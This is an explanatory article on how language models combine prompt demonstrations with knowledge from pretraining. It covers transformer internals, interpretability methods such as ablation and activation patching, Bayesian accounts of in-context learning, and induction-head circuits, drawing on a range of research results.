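# How language models combine the prompt with what they learned in pretraining, and why the mechanism is hard to trace

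## What the prompt and the trained weights each supply

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The estimate depends on the prompt, which changes with every use, and on the weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set during pretraining. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The weights then stay fixed, and they store whatever the model retains of grammar, word meaning and facts about the world.

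Some prompts need both sources. Here is a short one:

```
The bread was stale and nobody apologised -> bar
We stayed for dessert and sang on the way home -> foo
The room smelled of damp -> bar
Our guide knew every street and every joke -> foo
I asked for my money back ->
```

Most people would continue with "bar". A reader with no English could work out from these lines that the answer is either "foo" or "bar", and that the two come equally often, but could not tell which one fits the last line. Someone who knows English but sees only the last line would recognise a complaint, but nothing they have read connects complaints with "bar". The prompt supplies the code that pairs complaints with "bar", but the knowledge of English needed to recognise a complaint has to come from outside the prompt.

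If "good" replaces "foo" and "bad" replaces "bar", pretraining alone is almost enough to produce the answer, since "bad" is a natural word for a complaint. The examples support the same label. If the two words are then swapped, so that every complaint is labelled "good", the examples favour "good" for the last line, while the ordinary meaning of the words favours "bad".

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran this comparison on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. Each prompt held twelve demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its label. The classes were good and bad sentiment, animals and food, English and Spanish, or questions and statements. Gao and Gao scored each prompt by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label (the one the demonstrations imply) minus the log-probability of the alternative.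 With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a margin of *m* nats means that the model gives the correct label $e^m$ times the probability of the alternative.

| Labels | Meaning of the label words | Average margin (nats) | Odds at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols such as foo and bar | favours neither | 1.62 | 5 to 1 |
| The concept's own words | agrees with the demonstrations | 5.40 | about 220 to 1 |
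| The same words, exchanged | opposes the demonstrations | 0.35 | 1.4 to 1 |

The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, whatever they show, is half the sum of the last two margins, or about 2.9 nats. The part that follows the meanings of the words is half the difference, or about 2.5 nats, so the two parts nearly cancel when they oppose each other.

### Two senses of in-context learning

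Researchers call the ability to pick up such a code in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, introduced the term. It came to have a narrow sense, which is learning a task from demonstrations that a user puts in the prompt. Experimenters measure this by accuracy or margin on a chosen task.

The broad sense is based on the fact that the 500th token of a long text is easier to guess than the 50th, because by then the reader knows the subject, the names and the style. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a score, the model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it averages 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is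 −0.4, and a more negative score means a larger gain from context. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices do not change their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the score cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, define in-context learning as any case in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. They treat learning from demonstrations as a fairly small part of this category, which also includes following an instruction and working out what a pronoun refers to. Interpreting "it" in "The trophy won't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" requires both the prompt, which names the two objects, and general knowledge from pretraining, which is needed to work out which object must be smaller.

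A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. For example, a model that gets better at repeating the surnames in a news story improves its score on long texts, but may be no better at the foo and bar task. Both measures remain in use. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both a token-loss score and accuracy with demonstrations.

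Fine-tuning differs from in-context learning in either sense because it changes the weights. A developer continues the training on new examples, and the effect carries over to every later prompt. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the model no longer has the code if the demonstrations are deleted from the review prompt.

### One prediction, step by step

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the standard design. The final arrow of the review prompt is a convenient place to follow it.

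The model begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every later component adds its output. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at one position after $\ell$ layers is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

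where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ wrote there. No component erases anything. It can only add the opposite of what an earlier one wrote.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the arrow, a head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. Two more learned matrices give every position up to the arrow a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The head scores each position by how well its key matches the query, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

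$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

$d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 at three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the arrow.

Those weights sum to one whatever the scores are. If all three scores fall to −10, each position still gets a third of the attention, so a head that matches nothing in the prompt still retrieves something. Many trained heads work around this with an attention sink, a position (often the first) that receives the attention not given to other positions. If the sink has a score of 5 and three other positions have scores of 0, the sink gets 98% of the weight.

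The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for sinks, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of it. In Ran-Milo's task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' content when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A softmax layer can't produce the zeros by shrinking every token's value to zero, because it would then have no content to average when the trigger appeared. So any single-layer model with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink, and Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in some other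 designs, such as gated attention.

The MLP comes next. It works on each position separately, multiplying the vector up into a much wider one, applying a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplying back down. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts. Both apply weights learned in pretraining to vectors that carry information from the prompt, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that attention handles the prompt while MLPs supply the stored knowledge.

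After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the arrow with a learned direction for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the same total, which cancels in the ratio between two tokens. If "bar" has a logit of 4.0 and "foo" has 2.4, the margin is 1.6 nats and "bar" is about five times as likely.

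Components add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability a lot or very little. If a head adds 2 nats in favour of "bar" and only the two labels are possible, the probability of "bar" rises from 50% to 88% from an even start. If "bar" already leads by 4 nats, its probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. This is largely why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit differences over other measures.

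### Measuring what a component does

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, meaning a set of components and the connections that carry information between them, which together contribute to some behaviour. One small circuit pairs an earlier head with an induction head, which finds a previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers use three measurements to look for circuits. In the illustrations below, the review prompt has a margin of 1.6 nats for "bar" over "foo", and the figures for its parts are invented.

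**Direct contribution.** The final vector is a sum, so the margin is too. Each component's share is how far its output points towards "bar" and away from "foo", corrected for the final rescaling. For example, head A might contribute +1.0, head B +0.4, the MLPs −0.2 and everything else +0.4. When Gao and Gao calculated these shares, their totals matched the model's margins to within 0.05 nats on average. The method identifies the components that wrote the answer into the stream. It misses a head C that detected the complaint and sent that information to A, even if A could do nothing without it. A large direct contribution also doesn't guarantee a large overall effect, because a component may influence later ones that push the other way. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) raises this possibility, so its experiments patch each of the 45 components already singled out.

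In **ablation**, the experimenter replaces a component's output with a reference value, usually zero or the component's average over many prompts, and runs the model again. Suppose head A's average output favours neither label, and substituting it lowers the margin from 1.6 to 1.3. The head wrote 1.0 nats to the margin, but the model lost only 0.3 because later layers can compensate by writing more. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this compensation and finds it incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Applied to the margin here, that is −0.3 minus −1.0, or 0.7 nats of repair. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that a head does little. Substituting the average also fails to detect a head that adds 0.5 nats to "bar" on every prompt, because its output already equals its average.

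**Activation patching** compares two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the model's answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, not where it stores the landmark.

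In the review example, replacing the closing complaint with praise while keeping the demonstrations lowers the margin for "bar" from 1.6 to −1.4 nats. If copying head A's output from the complaint run into the praise run raises the margin to −0.2, that output alone restores 1.2 of the 3.0 nats between the runs, or 40%.

Copying an activation from the complaint run into the praise run tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, while copying in the other direction tests whether the answer needed it. These tests can give different results. If the answer requires both activations A and B, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, but damaging either one removes it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and damaging only one has no visible effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the metric and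 the way the experimenter corrupts the prompt can also change what a patch appears to show.

Patching has a more basic limit as a way to separate the prompt's contribution from pretraining's, because it detects only differences between the two runs, and both use the same weights. It misses whatever pretraining contributes equally to both, such as the ability to read English or to treat the arrow as a cue for a label.

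Gao and Gao's margins rule out the simplest account, in which the model adds a fixed amount for the prompt to a fixed amount for pretraining. The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations was about 2.9 nats when the labels were ordinary words. With foo and bar, whose meanings come only from the demonstrations, the whole margin was 1.62 nats. How much the examples count evidently depends on what the model learned about the labels in pretraining. The remaining questions are what rule the model uses to combine the two sources, which components carry it out, and why this is so hard to establish even for an open model, whose weights and activations anyone can read.

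## Three ways to combine a prior with evidence

Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, A and B. Based on pretraining alone, it gives A a probability of 0.9, which is the prior. A predictor with no initial preference would give A a probability of only 0.2 after reading the demonstrations. Three simple rules could combine these numbers into one prediction.

The model can add the logits. That amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

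$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{prior}}(y)\,p_{\text{context}}(y)$$

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and one source gives A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.2. The model can multiply the two probabilities for each answer, which gives 0.18 for A and 0.08 for B. A's share of the total is then 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The model can instead average the probabilities, which gives A 0.55 if both sources count equally. Or it can use one source and ignore the other, which gives A either 0.9 or 0.2.

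An experimenter can rarely identify the rule from one result. An average that puts 70% of the weight on the prior also gives 0.69, so the experimenter has to vary the inputs and see how the answer changes.

| Prior for A | Context-only prediction for A | Adding logits | Equal average | Choosing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.9 or 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.9 or 0.5 |
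| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.60 | 0.999 or 0.2 |

Neutral demonstrations don't change the prior when logits are added, but they move an average towards even odds. When the prior and the demonstrations favour the same answer, adding their logits gives a more confident result than either alone, while an average always falls between the two. Moderate evidence barely changes a nearly certain prior under addition, but in an average the prior has only its fixed weight.

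Choosing is easy to spot on a single prompt, but a mean over many prompts can hide it. If a model follows the prior on half its prompts and the demonstrations on the other half, its mean prediction is 0.55, the same as if it had averaged the two equally on every prompt.

### Adding evidence, averaging predictions

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a prior should change with evidence, and it uses both addition and averaging. Take two hypotheses about the labels in a set of reviews. Under $H$, "good" and "bad" have their ordinary meanings, and under $R$ somebody has swapped them. After $n$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

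$$\log\frac{p(H\mid x_{1:n})}{p(R\mid x_{1:n})}=\log\frac{p(H)}{p(R)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid H)}{p(x_i\mid R)}$$

The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, and each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted that example than the other did. The sum assumes that the examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, which fails if one example is a copy of an earlier one, because the copy adds no new evidence.

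If the prior odds are 9 to 1 for $H$ and each example favours $R$ by 2 to 1, the odds fall to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56. The fourth example therefore makes $R$ more likely than $H$, whose probability is now 0.36. In nats, the log odds start at 2.20 and each example subtracts 0.69.

After two of these examples, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, which is also the result of adding logits. The results match because a context-only prediction of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and two examples at 1 to 2 each multiply to the same odds. Adding logits is therefore the Bayesian rule as long as the context-only prediction started from even odds. If it already contained some of the pretraining prior, the sum would count that part twice.

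These are odds on hypotheses, and a language model has to predict a token. The Bayesian prediction, called the posterior predictive, averages over the hypotheses:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y\mid c,x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Suppose $H$ gives the label "bad" a probability of 0.95 for a new complaint, and $R$ gives it 0.10. With weights of 0.36 on $H$ and 0.64 on $R$, the prediction is about 0.41. Adding their logits would give 0.68, which is wrong because $H$ and $R$ are rival accounts of the same labels, and at most one of them is true.

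After ten examples the odds are about 1 to 114, and the average is almost exactly what $R$ alone predicts, so a Bayesian predictor looks as if it had chosen $R$. A model's behaviour can therefore resemble addition, averaging or choice within a single calculation, depending on what the experimenter measures and how much evidence the prompt contains.

### Why next-token training would favour it

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model has to use context to weigh hypotheses if its pretraining succeeds, even though nobody instructs it to.

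The training loss sums one term for each position in the text. Each term has a floor, the uncertainty that remains about the next token given all the tokens before it. A model reaches the floor only if its probabilities match the true ones for every context. When the statistics of the text don't change with position, the floor can't rise as the context grows, because an ideal predictor does no worse with more context. If the floor falls as the context grows, a model that has minimised its loss must predict better from longer contexts.

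For flips of a single coin with a known bias, the lowest achievable loss is the same at every position, because earlier flips give no information about the next one. It falls with position when the training sequences come from different sources and the early tokens help reveal which source produced them. Riechers and colleagues built a small corpus in which half the sequences mention only a Mr. Dursley and half only a Mr. Wonka, with filler words in between. At the first "Mr." the best possible prediction is an even split, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Once a name has appeared, the loss on the next name should be close to zero, and transformers trained on the corpus learned to predict it with high confidence.

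Their other example is a bag of coins with different biases, from which each training sequence uses one. With three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the ideal forecast of heads before any flips is 50%. One head shifts the weights on the coins from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and raises the forecast to 58%. If the coin is the fair one, this shift raises the expected loss slightly, from 0.693 to 0.707 nats. Riechers and colleagues predicted this early rise for fair coins and found it in trained transformers. With very many coins, the gap between the average loss and its final minimum shrinks as $1/(2\ell)$ after $\ell$ flips.

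The coin example also shows that a model's performance on one source depends on which other sources were in its training data. A model trained only on fair coins would never make the early mistake. The argument holds for any architecture, but only for contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training text, so it may not apply to a list of reviews labelled "foo" and "bar".

### Xie and colleagues' account of demonstrations

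In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied prompts made of demonstrations. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Their argument rests on five premises.

1. Every pretraining document has a hidden concept, drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation.
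2. The language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly, so its output for any prompt is the posterior predictive, averaged over concepts.
3. The demonstrations in a prompt are independent of one another but share one concept, $\theta^*$, which is among the concepts in pretraining and has a prior above zero.
4. The joins between demonstrations do limited damage. A prompt that pairs names with nationalities jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would rarely do. Xie and colleagues assume that no concept makes the separator (a new line, say) far more likely than another does, that demonstrations begin much as text after a separator normally begins, and that no transition is impossible under $\theta^*$.
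5. Each demonstration carries more signal about the concept than the joins take away. For every rival concept $\theta$, and demonstrations of $k$ tokens,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average log-likelihood advantage of the correct concept over the rival at token $j$. The two terms on the right-hand side bound the errors at the start of a demonstration and at the separator.

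The rest of the proof repeats the odds calculation. If every demonstration favours $\theta^*$ by a net 0.5 nats, ten of them cut a rival's relative weight by a factor of about 150. As the number of demonstrations grows without limit, only $\theta^*$ keeps any weight, and the model's most likely label becomes the correct one. The theorem covers only the most likely label, and doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right or that eight demonstrations are enough. For rivals too similar to $\theta^*$ to meet the fifth premise, Xie and colleagues prove the weaker result that the bound on the extra error shrinks as the demonstrations get longer.

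The premise of exact learning is the hardest to accept for a real model, so they also trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text made from five concepts. The test prompts had between 0 and 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, but stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the training transitions were random or the prompts came from concepts outside the original five. These results are good evidence that the mixture of concepts matters, at least in this small artificial setting.

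Other results from the same experiments fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 long demonstrations, a 12-layer transformer scored 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although their loss on held-out pretraining text was identical. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored 96%. Reordering four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. The theory describes the training distribution and assumes the network has learned it perfectly, so it can't explain differences between networks that fit the distribution about equally well.

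### A test that works for any prior

Xie and colleagues knew the concepts because they had created them. Nobody has a list of the concepts a commercial language model has learned, so a defender of the Bayesian view could explain almost any behaviour by assuming a strange prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) therefore tests a consequence of the Bayesian view that holds for any prior.

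It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin. A Bayesian model that treats the flips this way must give the same forecast for the next flip as for any later one, so long as it has seen the same data:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

Flips that a model generates for itself give it no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its forecast. This is the martingale property. For example, if every bias is equally likely at the start and the model observes one head, the chance of heads on the next flip is 2/3. If the model then generates that flip itself, a head would raise its forecast for the following flip to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is still 2/3.

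Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin flips and had them generate many continuations. They checked whether the average drifted and whether successive flips were correlated as they should be when they share an unknown bias. They used a Bayesian model to set the range of acceptable results. Over 25 generated flips, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the GPT-3 models mostly stayed within this range, while GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, results fell outside the range more often. When the data were 100 numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on 80 short patient records that paired a symptom with a disease.

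Another test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks with more flips. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than in the Bayesian reference, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long continuations are weaker evidence for this, as they recognise, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on short continuations are harder to dismiss, but they only rule out exact updating by a model that treats order as irrelevant. A Bayesian forecaster who thought the coin's bias might drift would fail the same test, and so could one that had learned from Xie and colleagues' documents, in which order matters.

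### How far from Bayesian, and in what way

Language models seem to treat coins as if their bias might drift. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the models' forecasts only roughly. Multiplying the weight of older evidence by a constant factor below 1 before each new flip improved the fit. The best factor for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, which limits the total weight of past evidence to about eight flips. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, or about two flips. Across eight models, the best factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

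Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips, and those without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips changed their predictions far more than the stated bias did. Still, a memory of two flips departs greatly from Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias, even if it suits a coin whose bias has just changed.

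Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, answer Falck and colleagues directly. They accept that the models violate exact Bayesian updating and ask what the violations cost in prediction. After 256 binary observations, the extra loss relative to an ideal Bayesian predictor was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight version. A fair coin flip, for comparison, carries one bit. (Both figures are for predictions blended with a 1% share of even odds, to rule out extreme errors.)

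After 256 observations, though, almost any sensible method agrees with the Bayesian one, including just reporting the observed frequency, so the better comparison is at four observations. At that point, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orderings, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency. They were only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to a frequency that included one imaginary observation of each outcome, but that adjusted frequency is itself a Bayesian forecast with a flat prior.

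Chlon and colleagues traced much of the sensitivity to order to positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. Restarting the position count in each demonstration cut the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 but slightly reduced accuracy. Small transformers that they trained without positional encoding showed almost no variation. The harm from order sensitivity isn't always tiny, however. When prompts contained unordered passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orderings improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's predictions by 0.104 nats per token, about ten times the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

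In all these tests, the model forecasts the same kind of thing that the prompt contains. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) separately tested the two parts of the Bayesian calculation, the weights on the hypotheses and the averaged prediction. They described four types of film viewer to a model, showed it 50 ratings by one viewer with the films labelled anonymously, and asked for the viewer's type and the viewer's rating of another film. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for each question were from the Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

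| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer but worse at matching the Bayesian rating forecast. All the models were bound to miss the forecast somewhat, because the prompt gave them only the average rating of each film by each type of viewer, while the Bayesian reference used the full spread of ratings. In a separate test with coins, smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Larger models therefore weren't simply closer to Bayesian behaviour, at least among these seven, which are modest by 2026 standards.

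### Shifting the prior from inside the model

Bayesian updating makes a sharper prediction if an experimenter can change the prior without touching the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to do this with activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. For each persona they made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set, and they varied its strength, $m$. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona, after $N$ demonstrations, is

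$$\log o = b + g\,N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

The constant $b$ stands for the prior, the middle term for the evidence, and the last term for the steering. Under strict Bayesian updating, equally informative examples would make the evidence grow in proportion to $N$. The exponent lets later examples count for less, as earlier work found they do.

With made-up values of $b=-4$, $g=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the persona becomes the likelier answer once $\sqrt{N}$ reaches 8, after 64 demonstrations. Steering that adds one nat lowers this to $\sqrt{N}=6$, or 36 demonstrations. Modest steering can therefore replace many demonstrations, and near the threshold it can flip the model's behaviour.

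Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over five personas, and 0.97 for crossover points. This strongly supports addition in log-odds. It more weakly supports calling the steering term a change of prior, because one extra piece of evidence could produce the same constant shift. Bigelow and colleagues call it a prior because it doesn't depend on the prompt. The sum holds only for moderate steering. Steering usually worked in just one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

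The formula was fitted to averages over many prompts. A mean of 0.7 could come from a probability of 0.7 on every prompt, or from a probability near 1 on 70% of prompts and near 0 on the rest. The smooth curve therefore doesn't rule out that the model chooses either the prior or the evidence on each prompt.

### What a fitted rule leaves open

Even a perfect fit on every prompt would not identify the mechanism. In the opening example, one attention head could write 2.2 nats for A, the value of the prior, while another wrote 1.4 nats against it, or a single MLP could write the difference of 0.8. Either way, the model would give A a probability of 0.69. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The fit is an impressive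 description of behaviour, but because it doesn't use the weights, it can't show which components do the averaging.

Gupta and colleagues found that the total attention a model gave to a block of coin flips had almost no correlation with the quality of its estimate (0.02 for one block and −0.03 for the other). Chlon and colleagues learned more from patching. They found a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B that carried the running count of outcomes. Copying the activations along those directions at layer 24 from one prompt to another restored 88% of the difference in the logits, while random directions restored none of it. So the model uses the count, but the experiment doesn't identify which heads or MLPs compute it or later turn it into a prediction.

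Riechers and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which has no attention heads, on the sequences about Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka. During training, its loss showed the same abrupt drop that researchers associate with induction heads in transformers.

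## Copying from the prompt against learned word-pair statistics

A two-layer transformer is small enough for researchers to write down what each weight matrix should contain and then check whether training produces it. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) does this for a task that sometimes requires copying from the prompt and sometimes using statistics learned in training.

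Bietti and colleagues used artificial text with 65 distinct characters. Most characters follow bigram statistics, which give the probability of each character given the one before it. They took these from a small collection of Shakespeare and kept them the same in every sequence. Each sequence also has a few trigger characters, and each trigger is always followed by the same output character within that sequence. If "t" is a trigger with the output "s", every "t" in the sequence has an "s" after it, but in the next sequence the output might be "k". They usually drew the outputs uniformly from all 65 characters, so the weights can't store them in advance.

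In one version of the task, the triggers are always the same few characters. In the other, each sequence has its own triggers, so "t" is sometimes a trigger and sometimes an ordinary character. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer predicted over 99% of outputs correctly with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer got only about 55% right. These figures exclude each trigger's first occurrence, where the output could only be guessed.

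### How two layers copy

The two-layer model succeeds by forming an induction head. Anthropic researchers first described this mechanism in 2021, in small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues found that such heads also form in larger language models, at about the time the loss suddenly drops.

Suppose that "ts" appeared earlier in the sequence and the latest character is "t" again.

1. At the position of "s", a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies "t" from there, in a re-coded form that later components can tell apart from an ordinary "t". The residual stream at that position now holds both "s" and a marker for the "t" that came before it.
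2. At the latest "t", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from "t". The query matches keys that contain the marker for "t", so the head attends to the position of "s".
3. The head copies "s" from that position and adds to its logit.

A single layer can't do this, because the key at the position of "s" depends only on "s" and its position, not on the character before it. One layer can still detect which characters are unusually common in the sequence, which may be how it reaches 55%.

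With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for the triggers used in training, so the copying circuit itself stores some of what was learned in training, namely which characters should trigger copying. With random triggers, the head was active for every repeated character, so the rest of the model had to weigh the copied character against the global statistics.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

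Each step of the circuit needs a matrix that turns one vector into another, such as a copied "s" into a higher logit for "s". Bietti and colleagues treat these matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors as a sum:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}$$

The $u_i$ are possible inputs, the $v_j$ are possible outputs, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. The term $v_j u_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every entry of $v_j$ by every entry of $u_i$. If the inputs have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by $u_1$ cancels every term without $u_1$ and leaves $\sum_j \alpha_{1j}v_j$. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. For vectors with 128 entries, the size Bietti and colleagues used, the overlap between two random ones is typically about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, so one matrix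 can hold many input-output pairs with only slight interference.

Gradient descent produces matrices of this kind. Bietti and colleagues show that, in a simple model with fixed input and output vectors, every update is a sum of outer products of those vectors, each weighted in proportion to the gap between the predicted and true probability of that input-output pair.

To make the memories easy to read, they also simplified the transformer. They froze the character vectors and several matrices at random values and replaced the MLP with a single matrix. This left four matrices to train.

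| Matrix | Pairs it should store | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix | each position and the one before it | the head attends to the previous character |
| Second-layer key matrix | each possible trigger and its marker | the head attends to whatever came after the trigger |
| Second-layer output matrix | each copied character and its own logit | copying a character raises its logit |
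| Feed-forward matrix | each character and every possible next character | the global statistics reach the logits |

The feed-forward matrix differs from the others in that its links have graded strengths:

$$W_F=\sum_{u,v}\log\pi(v\mid u)\;o_v e_u^{\top}$$

Here $\pi(v\mid u)$ is the global probability that $v$ comes after $u$, $e_u$ is the input vector for $u$, and $o_v$ is the direction that raises the logit of $v$. When the current character is $q$, the matrix adds $\log\pi(v\mid q)$ to the logit of each $v$. If nothing else contributed to the logits, the softmax would turn these logarithms back into the global probabilities.

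With fixed triggers, the feed-forward matrix can leave out the entries for the triggers, so that the induction head alone predicts what follows them. With random triggers, the matrix can't leave those entries out, because the model needs the global statistics for "t" in every sequence where "t" is an ordinary character.

### Global statistics first, copying later

When Bietti and colleagues trained the four matrices together, the model picked up the global statistics early and took much longer to copy accurately.

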